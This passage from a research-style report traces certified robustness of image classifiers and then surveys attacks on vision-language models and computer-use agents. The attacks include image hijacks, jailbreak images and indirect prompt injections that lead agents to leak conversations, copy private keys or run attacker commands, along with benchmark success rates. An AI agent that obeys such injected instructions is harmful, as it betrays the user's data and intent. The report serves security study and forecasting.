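Tighter methods keep track of how neurons depend on each other, but they helped less than researchers had hoped. Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to compute the best bounds that a large class of these methods could give (*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, 2019). These bounds were not much closer to the results of attacks than the bounds from existing methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presented a method that overcomes this particular limit.

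Training a network to suit the proof has mattered more. The developer calculates the guaranteed worst case for each training image, instead of using an attack as in adversarial training, and adjusts the weights to improve it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that a network trained this way can adapt to a crude proof method. For one such network, the crude method, which uses simple intervals, certified 26.7% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, while two normally tighter methods certified 17.3% and 8.6%.

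A related approach carries one number through the network instead of a range for every neuron. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a limit, L, on how steeply the whole network's output can change. For ordinary networks the product is usually too large to be useful, so developers build layers whose constant is 1, for instance from matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certificate for such a network:

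radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. If L is 1 and the top label leads by 0.3, no change smaller than 0.21 can change the top label. The calculation takes one run of the network.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify any classifier without looking inside it. Their procedure is:

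1. Make 100 copies of the image, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and take the classifier's most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to find a probability p that the label's true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify the label within the radius below. Otherwise give no answer.

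radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. That classifier has a flat boundary between two labels, 2.326 standard deviations from the image. If an attacker moves the image 0.5, or one standard deviation, towards the boundary, the vote for the correct label falls from 99% to 91%. After a move of 1.16, the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same initial vote keeps its majority after any move shorter than 1.16, so the guarantee holds for networks of any size or design.

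The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then gave no label for 12% of images.

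### Records at 8/255

The table shows the rise in the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 per pixel value. Most of the figures come from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced SortNet. The fifth column shows how the same network did against an attack, and the last gives the leaderboard's record for robust accuracy at the time.

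| Date | Method | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Same network under attack | Robust accuracy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Convex adversarial polytope | 21.78% | 28.67% | – | 44.04% |
| October 2018 | Interval bounds | 31.56% | 49.49% | – | 44.04% |
| June 2019 | CROWN-IBP (intervals plus tighter bounds) | 33.06% | 45.98% | 34.58% | 59.53% |
| February 2021 | ℓ∞-distance network with added layers | 35.42% | 50.80% | 36.51% | 65.87% |
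| October 2021 | ℓ∞-distance network, better training | 40.06% | 54.30% | 41.84% | 66.56% |
| October 2022 | SortNet | 40.39% | 54.84% | 41.50% | 66.56% |
| May 2023 | SortNet with generated images | 41.78% | 54.75% | – | 70.69% |

The October 2018 figure is the developers' own. When the SortNet group repeated the training, they got 29.19%.

Certified accuracy rose from 31.56% in October 2018 to 41.78% in May 2023, or about 2.2 points a year. Nearly half of the gain came in 2021, when better training of one kind of network added 4.6 points. At the 2018–2023 rate, the share of images without a correct, certified answer would halve in about 20 years, compared with 9.3 years for the error in robust accuracy at its post-2020 rate. No later result seems to have passed 41.78%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, June 2026) reports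 35.84% certified accuracy, with 53.69% ordinary accuracy, as the best result for ReLU networks, the common type whose neurons replace negative values with zero. If the standstill since 2023 is included, the uncertified share would take about 35 years to halve.

At this budget, the gap between the certified and empirical records has widened from 12.5 points in October 2018 to 28.9 in May 2023 and 31.9 in April 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues set their record. Brau and colleagues, by contrast, write that a decade of work on Lipschitz networks has narrowed the gap between certified and empirical robustness.

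Weak proofs explain little of the gap. SortNet scored 41.50% under attack and 40.39% with proof, so a perfect proof method could have added at most 1.1 points. The networks that allow such proofs are less capable. SortNet classifies only 55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94% for Bartoldson's network. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate and more robust under attack, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verification programs can't certify them in a reasonable time.

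Developers can trade certified accuracy for ordinary accuracy, or the reverse. In the 2019 work on CROWN-IBP, a version that gave more weight to unaltered images had 54.53% ordinary accuracy, 8.6 points more than the record-holder, but its certified accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Both figures still rose between 2018 and 2022, certified accuracy from 21.78% to 40.39% and ordinary accuracy from 28.67% to 54.84%. Certification also became much faster. On the same type of graphics card, certifying the whole test set took more than two hours with the 2018 method and eight seconds with SortNet.

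Generated images, which drove recent gains in robust accuracy, have helped certified accuracy less. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) used them to raise SortNet's published result by 1.39 points. Going from 5 million to 10 million images added only 0.26 points, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

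The design of the networks may be a bigger obstacle to certified accuracy. The SortNet paper proves that a standard network with a Lipschitz limit for per-pixel changes can't approximate a function as simple as "the third-largest of these inputs", however large the network is. SortNet avoids this limitation by sorting its signals, but its accuracy is still low on harder images. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, its best version reached 9.54% certified accuracy at a budget of 1/255 and 14.79% accuracy without an attack. AdvXL's robust accuracy on ImageNet is 71.0% at four times that budget.

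### Records under Euclidean budgets

Certificates have improved faster when the perturbation budget is measured by Euclidean distance. The next table shows smoothing results at a radius of 0.5, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. It draws on the comparison in Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*.

| Date | Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
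| February 2018 | PixelDP | 2.0% (44.0%) | 16.0% (33.0%) |
| February 2019 | Cohen | 43.0% (75.0%) | 49.0% (67.0%) |
| June 2019 | SmoothAdv (adds adversarial training) | 63.4% (80.1%) | 56.0% (65.0%) |
| January 2020 | MACER (trains for a larger radius) | 59.0% (81.0%) | 57.0% (68.0%) |
| June 2022 | Diffusion denoiser | 65.5% (91.2%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |

From February 2019 to June 2022, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by 6.6 points a year, and the uncertified share fell at a rate that would halve it in 4.1 years. The gains came in steps, as they did on the leaderboard for robust accuracy. The last method added 14 of the 22 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 20 of the 22.5 points came in the first four months, with the help of extra training images.

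The 2022 advance needed no new theory and no new training for ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to an existing classifier with 88.6% accuracy. Ordinary accuracy dropped by 5.8 points at the lowest noise level and by 11.5 at the next, but stayed higher than that of earlier smoothed classifiers. Most of the gain came from better image models that other researchers had built for other purposes, as with Wang's 2023 leaderboard record.

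The method loses its advantage at larger distances, certifying 13.1% of ImageNet at a radius of 3, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) improved results at middle distances by taking a further vote over slightly altered copies of each cleaned image. It raised the best accuracy at a radius of 1.5 to 53.0%. The paper gives the previous best as 36.0%, but an earlier method had already reached 39.8%.

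These gains require a lot of computation. Classifying the 100,000 noisy copies for one CIFAR-10 certificate takes about two minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, at the speed Carlini and colleagues report. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier and certifies over 70% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. But each image takes 10⁸ to 10⁹ runs of the network, so its tests used only 512 images from each dataset.

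Recent smoothing papers mostly improve on selected competitors or reduce computation. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, which is higher than all its chosen baselines but 20 points below the 2023 result. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that has lower certified accuracy on ImageNet than the diffusion methods but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

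Lipschitz networks have made the steadiest recent progress. The usual test is CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14:

| Date | Network | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Generated images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Cayley | 61.4% | 74.6% | no |
| May 2021 | SOC | 62.6% | 76.3% | no |
| 2022 | LOT | 64.3% | 77.1% | no |
| May 2023 | LOT, larger | 69.05% | 81.42% | yes |
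| May 2025 | BRONet | 78.3% | 87.2% | yes |
| January 2026 | LipNeXt | 81.7% | 92.7% | yes |

Certified accuracy has risen by about 4.3 points a year, and the uncertified share has halved every 4.4 years. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose by 18 points. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached these levels with 512 million weights, compared with BRONet's 68 million, and a method that needs less computation to keep each layer's matrix from stretching its input. When trained without generated images, the paper's larger networks became more accurate on unaltered images but lost certified accuracy, much as adversarially trained networks overfit small datasets.

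ImageNet has been harder. At the same radius, certified accuracy rose from 35.0% in 2023 to 41.2% for a LipNeXt with 2 billion weights. A version half that size reached 40.3%. At a radius of 1, the larger network's certified accuracy is 22.4%, well below the 54.3% that smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reached in 2022. However, LipNeXt's guarantee is certain and takes only one run of the network.

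The small budget explains much of the apparent speed of progress. A Euclidean change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only 0.65/255, about a twelfth of the leaderboard's budget. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per value, a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. By 2022, smoothing methods had certified at most 39.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1. For a 224 by 224 photograph, even a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1.

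The conversion works well at smaller per-pixel budgets. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reached 71.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, up from 62.9% for the original diffusion denoiser. But robustness at small budgets doesn't automatically carry over to large ones. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tested a BRONet with 70.6% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Its accuracy was 21.0% under an attack with a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

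### From pixels to patches, prompts and agents

Some certificates cover changes that are large but confined to one place. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, defends against an attacker who can put anything inside one small square of the image. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole square, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of these masks, no patch of that size can change the final answer. The method certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a square covering 2% of the image, and its accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%.

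Such a guarantee applies to readable text too, if the text fits inside the square. It works for photographs because a dog is usually still recognisable with part of the picture covered. But an agent often has to read the region that the attacker controls, such as an email or a product review, and the attacker's text may fill most of the screen.

For language models, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check in 2023. Suppose an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end. The defence removes one token, then two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on every version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original as harmful, the defence also catches the disguised one. The number of versions grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. The guarantee holds only if removing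 the added tokens leaves a recognisably harmful request. This may not be true of a prompt injection, which can consist entirely of ordinary words, such as a request to forward an email, and be harmful only because the user didn't ask for it.

Smoothing could in principle certify a vision-language model, since it assumes nothing about the network, but it relies on a majority vote among the model's answers to noisy copies of the input. Thousands of noisy copies of a screenshot may produce thousands of differently worded replies, so someone would first have to sort the replies into a fixed set of answers or actions. Certification would also take a lot of computation. At 10,000 copies per screenshot, the number Carlini and colleagues used for ImageNet, a task with 50 screenshots would require 500,000 runs of the model.

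Lipschitz certificates need only one run of the model, but they don't fit the usual design of vision-language models. Most of these models rely on attention, which lets each part of the input draw on every other part, and standard attention has no simple Lipschitz limit. LipNeXt replaces attention with fixed shifts of the image's features, but Hu and colleagues leave training it on large sets of captioned images to future work.

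A vision-language model with a perfect certificate for small pixel changes could still follow instructions written in an image. On a scale of 0 to 1, turning a white pixel black changes each of its three colour values by 1, a Euclidean distance of about 1.73. That exceeds the radius of 1.5 at which DiffSmooth certified 53% of ImageNet. Adding a line of text with 1,000 black pixels to a white page is a distance of about 55. The text also changes each colour value by about 32 times the per-pixel budget of 8/255. A certificate for that budget would cover only text that differs from its background by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and an attacker has no reason to write that faintly.

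A larger radius would not solve this problem. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Stability is the right goal when a change to an image leaves its meaning alone. But if the meeting time in an email changes from three o'clock to four, a calendar agent should act differently, even though only a few pixels have changed. A certificate that covered all readable text would require the agent to do the same thing whatever the email said. A useful agent has to respond to some text and ignore other text, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for. Guarantees against readable instructions therefore have to come from the design of the system around the model, which can limit what the agent is able to do after reading them.

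## What changes when the target is an agent that sees

Most of the rates so far come from image classifiers. If we apply them to agents, we are using classifiers as the reference class, the past cases from which a forecast takes its base rate. Since 2023, researchers have used altered images to attack models that process images and generate text, and then to attack agents built on those models. The results support the comparison for some attacks and undermine it for others.

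### Images that control what a model writes

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether a chatbot trained to be harmless stays harmless when an attacker optimises its input. They first tried two automated text attacks, each of which could insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation. The attacks made Vicuna, an open chatbot with such training, produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the group built test problems on an older model, GPT-2, and solved them by brute force, so they knew solutions existed. The better of the two attacks solved only 11% of these problems, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its low success rate against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that the model was robust.

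The group's image attacks succeeded every time against three open models that accept pictures (LLaVA, Mini GPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter). Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as with a classifier, while text allows only jumps from one token to another. Attacking LLaVA took changes between a fifth and a third as large as the other models needed, although all three have similar designs.

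Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, showed how much control such an image can give an attacker. They tried to make a version of LLaVA do four things: write a sentence of the attacker's choice, copy the user's conversation into an email command, comply with harmful requests, and answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. They tested each image with user requests they had not used to make it.

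| Largest change per pixel value | Chosen sentence | Leaked conversation | Harmful requests | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |

Three of the four attacks hardly work at a perturbation budget of 2/255 but mostly succeed at 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Changing a belief consistently across many questions needs a larger budget.

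The attack is also easier when the attacker's square stays in a fixed position. An attacker who controlled a fixed square covering 7% of the picture could make the model produce the chosen sentence 95% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the picture to succeed as often.

Bailey and colleagues pointed out that the CIFAR-10 robustness record rose slowly after 2020. They warned that image hijacks could stay unsolved for years if they were as hard to defend against as attacks on classifiers.

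### Images that control what an agent does

An agent's output matters only if it leads to an action. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 tasks for agents that use a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only their own listing. They might want the agent to put their product in the cart or treat a false price as real. They can change each pixel value by up to 16/256 in one picture, which takes up less than 5% of the page.

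Many agents of the time used a captioner, a small separate model that describes each picture in words. Captioners often have public weights, which gives the attacker full access to one part of an otherwise closed system. When an agent had no open captioner, the group altered the picture to fool several versions of CLIP and relied on the same picture to fool GPT-4o.

| What the attacker changed | Agent | Attacker's goal reached |
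|---|---|---|
| Picture, aimed at an open captioner | GPT-4V | 67% |
| Picture, aimed at an open captioner | GPT-4o | 31% |
| Picture, aimed at captions that GPT-4o writes itself | GPT-4o | 19% |
| Picture, no captions | GPT-4o | 10% |
| Text of the listing | GPT-4o | 40% |

These rates are for cases where the agent sees the altered listing, because every task starts on the page that contains it. The tasks are also ones a good agent had already completed without an attack.

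Extra components helped only while the attacker ignored them. One version of the agent had an evaluator, a second model that reviews the finished work and can make the agent try again. Attack success fell from 31% without an evaluator to 25% with one that was given only clean captions. When the evaluator was given the altered captions too, success rose to 36%. A check that compared the captioner's description with GPT-4o's own stopped nearly all attacks on the captioner. But the attack on GPT-4o's captions corrupted 38% of them, so an attacker who knew about the check could get past it some of the time. Defences of image classifiers failed in the same way when attackers adapted to them.

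*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacked agents that control a whole Windows computer. The attacks altered an image covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output exactly matched a malicious program of 33 or 52 tokens, which the agent's software would then run. The agent used Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with public weights.

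An image made for one task and one screen worked every time in that situation. It also worked in 31% to 100% of attempts with other tasks, but never when the rest of the screen looked different. Images made using 12 tasks and 12 screens together succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts with new tasks on new screens. Their success rate ranged from 24% to 98% when different software labelled the buttons on the screen. When the agent first had to find its own way to the social media site, they succeeded in 38% to 67% of attempts on new screens.

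A single attack image made using three Llama models could control those models at least nine times out of ten, but it failed on a fourth model from the same family.

### From model output to completed action

In *AgentHijack*, published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues tracked whether each attack changed the computer. They defined 15 malicious goals, five each against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's data and services. Examples are copying a private key, altering a configuration file and stopping a network service. They combined each goal with two kinds of web page and four harmless user tasks, making 120 cases. They ran each case once on each of five open or publicly available models, for 600 runs in total.

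The three measures are all shares of those 600 cases:

- T-ASR is the share in which the model's output contains the attacker's complete target text.
- TAPR is the share in which the agent's parser recognises the attacker's action in the model's text. The agent has to open a terminal and enter the command in the right format.
- E2E-ASR is the share in which a program that inspects the computer afterwards finds the intended change, for instance that the copied key exists.

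| Model | T-ASR | TAPR | E2E-ASR | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | returned to the user's task |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% | wrote explanations or broken commands |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% | returned to the user's task |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% | kept inspecting the page |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | clicked in the wrong place or repeated itself |
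| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% | |

The first drop, from 507 cases to 282, occurred when the model's text did not become a usable action. Some models added explanation around the command or garbled its format, and others produced a single click instead. The way T-ASR was measured may also explain part of the drop. One passage in the paper calls it an offline measure, taken on saved screenshots, but the formal definition counts online cases. If it was offline, some attacks failed at this point because a live page renders, crops and compresses the image slightly differently.

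The second drop, from 282 to 122, happened while the agent carried out the action. It typed into the wrong window, did things in the wrong order, entered an incomplete command or lacked the necessary permission.

Most of these losses came from agents that were clumsy or easily distracted, and few came from a defence. Better agents might make fewer such mistakes when pursuing an attacker's goal, but the evidence is mixed. In the web experiments by Wu and colleagues, agents that completed more of the users' tasks generally completed more of the attacker's too, although GPT-4o did well on users' tasks with relatively low attack success. Among the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the larger Qwen model was much harder to hijack than the smaller one.

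The 20.3% average also depends heavily on one model. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 completed attacks, and the rate for the other four models together is 11.5%. Since all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the rate might be lower for an agent that was only reading or shopping.

These attacks also depend on where the image appears on the page. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues' altered image produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position it was made for, but in none of 96 attempts across eight nearby positions. Aichberger and colleagues varied the icons and posts around their images but also kept the images in a predictable place. An attacker on the open web usually can't know the size of the agent's window or how far it has scrolled.

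### Whether altered images carry over to closed models

All the hijacks that forced a model to write an exact command relied on access to its weights. The companies that sell the leading agents keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker has to design the image using another model and hope it also works on the target.

Image jailbreaks often don't transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found that images made to break one model's safety training rarely worked on others. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from identical weights and differed only in later training. The study concluded that vision-language models appear more robust to transferred attacks than image classifiers, where altered images have been known to transfer between networks since 2013. Jailbreaks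 may transfer poorly because an image has so many adjustable values that the attack fits the quirks of a single model. Bailey and colleagues also found poor transfer. An image made using two models forced them to output the attacker's chosen sentence 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but it never worked on a third.

Other groups have had more success. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, report that an image made on several models at once also worked on model designs it had not been made for. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested images made on an open Qwen model, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, against three closed models from 2024. On average, the images drew harmful answers from GPT-4o in 17.0% of attempts, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 29.6% and from Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34.8%. An earlier attack reached 5.9% to 11.6%. The comparison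 gives no rate for unaltered images, so the models might have given some of these answers without the attack.

The highest success rates are for a simpler goal, making a model mistake one picture for another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five current closed models: three from the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method.

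These results conflict less than they seem to, because the attacks were designed to produce different effects. Bailey and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the attacks then known to transfer between models changed what a model saw in a picture, while their own hid an instruction in it. Different models learn to recognise roughly the same objects, so an image that looks like a dog to one may well look like a dog to another. A pattern that makes a model write 52 particular tokens depends much more on that model's internal details.

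An attacker can manipulate some agents just by making them misperceive an image. A shopping agent that mistakes a cheap watch for an expensive one may buy it without receiving any hidden command. Wu and colleagues used this kind of attack to reach the attacker's goal in 10% to 19% of tasks without any access to GPT-4o. It worked better when the picture filled more of the screen and when no nearby text described the real object. In a simulation with a small picture, a truthful description lowered the success rate from 29% to 13%. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects an agent much better against exact commands than against false impressions, and the October 2026 result suggests that the protection against false impressions is weakening.

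### What robust image encoders have gained

Most vision-language models use an image encoder to turn a picture into numbers that the language model can process. Developers often reuse the same few encoders, so a weakness in one can affect many products. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) used only the encoder to make images that broke the safety training of several models. An attacker who knows which public encoder a closed model contains may therefore be able to attack it without access to the rest of the model.

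Because many models share the same encoder, one robust encoder could also protect many models. ΔCLIP, the encoder that Wang, Xie and colleagues trained on attacked images from the web, was much more robust at 4/255 than earlier versions of CLIP and lost little clean accuracy. It also allowed training a whole vision-language model on attacked images, which had failed with an ordinary encoder.

Bailey and colleagues' hijacks began to work at a budget of 4/255, so a robustness gain at that level matters against an attacker who wants a picture to look untouched. But Liu and colleagues allowed changes eight times as large, and a web page can display a strange-looking image without raising suspicion. Even at 4/255, ΔCLIP misclassifies four in ten ImageNet pictures. A robust encoder also does not stop written instructions, because a model that reads a page accurately will read the attacker's sentence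 accurately too.

### What favours the attacker and what favours the defender

Several features make an agent harder to secure than a classifier:

- An agent has no fixed set of right answers. A test photograph has one correct label, but many sequences of clicks can complete a task, and deleting a folder may be what one user wants and a disaster for another.
- Its inputs have no natural bound, since no perturbation budget limits what a web page can contain.
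- It works in many steps and remembers earlier ones. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, argue that this can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole task. The user may not notice, either. In one of Liu and colleagues' successful attacks, the agent copied the target file and then went back to installing the software that the user had asked for.
- It takes in text and pixels together, so the attacker can choose the weaker channel. Against GPT-4o without an open captioner, text in the listing worked two to four times as often as an altered picture.

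Someone attacking an agent faces problems that the designers of classifier benchmarks deliberately removed. RobustBench gives the attacker the network's weights, the exact image and its position. Someone attacking a commercial agent usually doesn't know the weights, can't see the user's request and has to guess what else will be on the screen. The attack must also keep working through every later stage, and it can fail if the agent misplaces a single click.

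Altered images are harder to detect than malicious text. Filters can look for suspicious sentences, but Aichberger and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to detect altered images, and all the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 failed. The hijack may be easier to detect from the agent's actions, since an agent asked to summarise a page has little reason to open a terminal.

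An attack that rarely succeeds is still a threat when many people use the same agent, because the attacker can publish an image once and wait for agents to encounter it. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success would compromise hundreds of systems if agents had hundreds of millions of users.

### Whether the new problems are harder

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the ICML version of their 2025 paper, argues that the history of image classifiers is too hopeful a guide for language models, whose security lacks the clear goal, limited attacker and simple score that the image problem had. It warns that another decade of work may therefore achieve little. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which sells language models.

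For prompt injection, the argument has three parts:

1. The problem is harder to define. The attacker's goal is often clear, such as sending an email, but nobody can list the inputs to rule out. Researchers therefore have no agreed simple version of the problem on which to compare defences.
2. It is harder to solve. Automated attacks on classifiers reliably find very harmful inputs, which developers can use in training. With text, people still write many of the best attacks by hand, so developers mostly train on attacks that are already known.
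3. It is harder to evaluate. A proper test needs a realistic agent with working tools. Companies also change their systems without notice, so a result from one month may not be reproducible in the next.

Altered images fit this argument less well than text does. Carlini, Bailey and Aichberger's groups all used the gradient to find attacks automatically, as in image classification. *AgentHijack* also has a fixed region, a fixed budget and a program that checks the result, so it is close to the well-defined problems that Rando and colleagues recommend. Repeating it each year on new models would give a trend comparable to the RobustBench record.

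Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that researchers chose a harder problem because it is the real one, and that the old budget of 8/255 was always a simplification. This reply explains the lack of progress but doesn't dispute it. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks but see little improvement against the worst ones.

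Preventing an agent from taking a bad action can be easier than making a classifier always give the right answer. A classifier has to recognize a horse even when an attacker has altered the image, whereas an agent that sees something odd can stop and ask the user. Some actions, such as sending a private key to a stranger, are also almost never right. Rando and colleagues object that an attacker can reach the same forbidden result by many routes, including a series of requests that each look harmless. This objection is stronger for dangerous knowledge, which a model can express in countless ways, than for actions, which an agent can take only through a limited set of tools. It still has some force for actions, because something an attacker wants, such as forwarding an email, is sometimes what the user wants too.

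The most important reply for deployment is that the model need not be robust on its own if the system around it makes successful attacks rare and limits their damage. Rando and colleagues agree that layers of protection have helped users, but they worry that outsiders can't test systems that are complex and secret. Much of this criticism is about secrecy, which a company could address by publishing its design and letting researchers attack it. Their argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that any model will be impossible to fool, but much less reason to doubt that an agent can be safe enough for a particular job.

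### Which parts of the record apply

Classifiers are a fair reference class for attacks that alter images and target models with public weights. The attacker uses the same method and succeeds with comparable budgets, and adversarial training is again the main source of robustness. A forecaster can start from the slow rate of progress on CIFAR-10 and the faster rate on ImageNet, then adjust for two differences. Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as a failure, while a hijacker needs one specific output that the agent's software will accept, so the classification figures exaggerate the risk of a hijack. But attackers of agents can make larger changes to the image than the leaderboard allows, which makes the figures too optimistic. It isn't clear from the available experiments which effect is larger.

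The same record overstates the current risk from altered images to closed models, because it is based on attackers with full access. It may become more accurate as attacks transfer better between models. A forecast for a closed agent should therefore assume that secret weights will at most delay attacks, especially if the agent bases decisions on how things look.

The rates of improvement in robust accuracy have no clear equivalent for attacks that use readable instructions. The history of broken defences still helps a forecaster decide how much to discount a published success rate, but estimating the speed of improvement requires repeated tests of agents themselves.

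## How fast measured resistance to hijacking has improved since 2025

Developers repeat a small group of tests on each new model and publish the results in system cards. For agents, these results are the nearest equivalent to the long record of RobustBench, which has used the same standard attack since 2020. In most of these tests, attackers succeeded far less often by September 2026 than a year earlier. But the tests changed along with the models, so a lower attack success rate doesn't always mean a safer agent.

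### From Agent Red Teaming to a harder benchmark

In 2025, nearly all agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Even the more robust models gave little protection against a persistent attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by the security company Gray Swan. Very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rates for rival models went as high as 92%.

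By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped using ART. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both now report results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. "Indirect" means that the instructions reach the agent through content it reads rather than from the user. Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several developers, following a public competition described in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026). Participants tried to make leading models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying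 files or sending money. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and controlling a graphical desktop. Gray Swan kept the attacks that transferred well between models. The July 2026 version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and by September there were about 1,800 in 37.

The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Opus, Sonnet and Fable are Anthropic's models.

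| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

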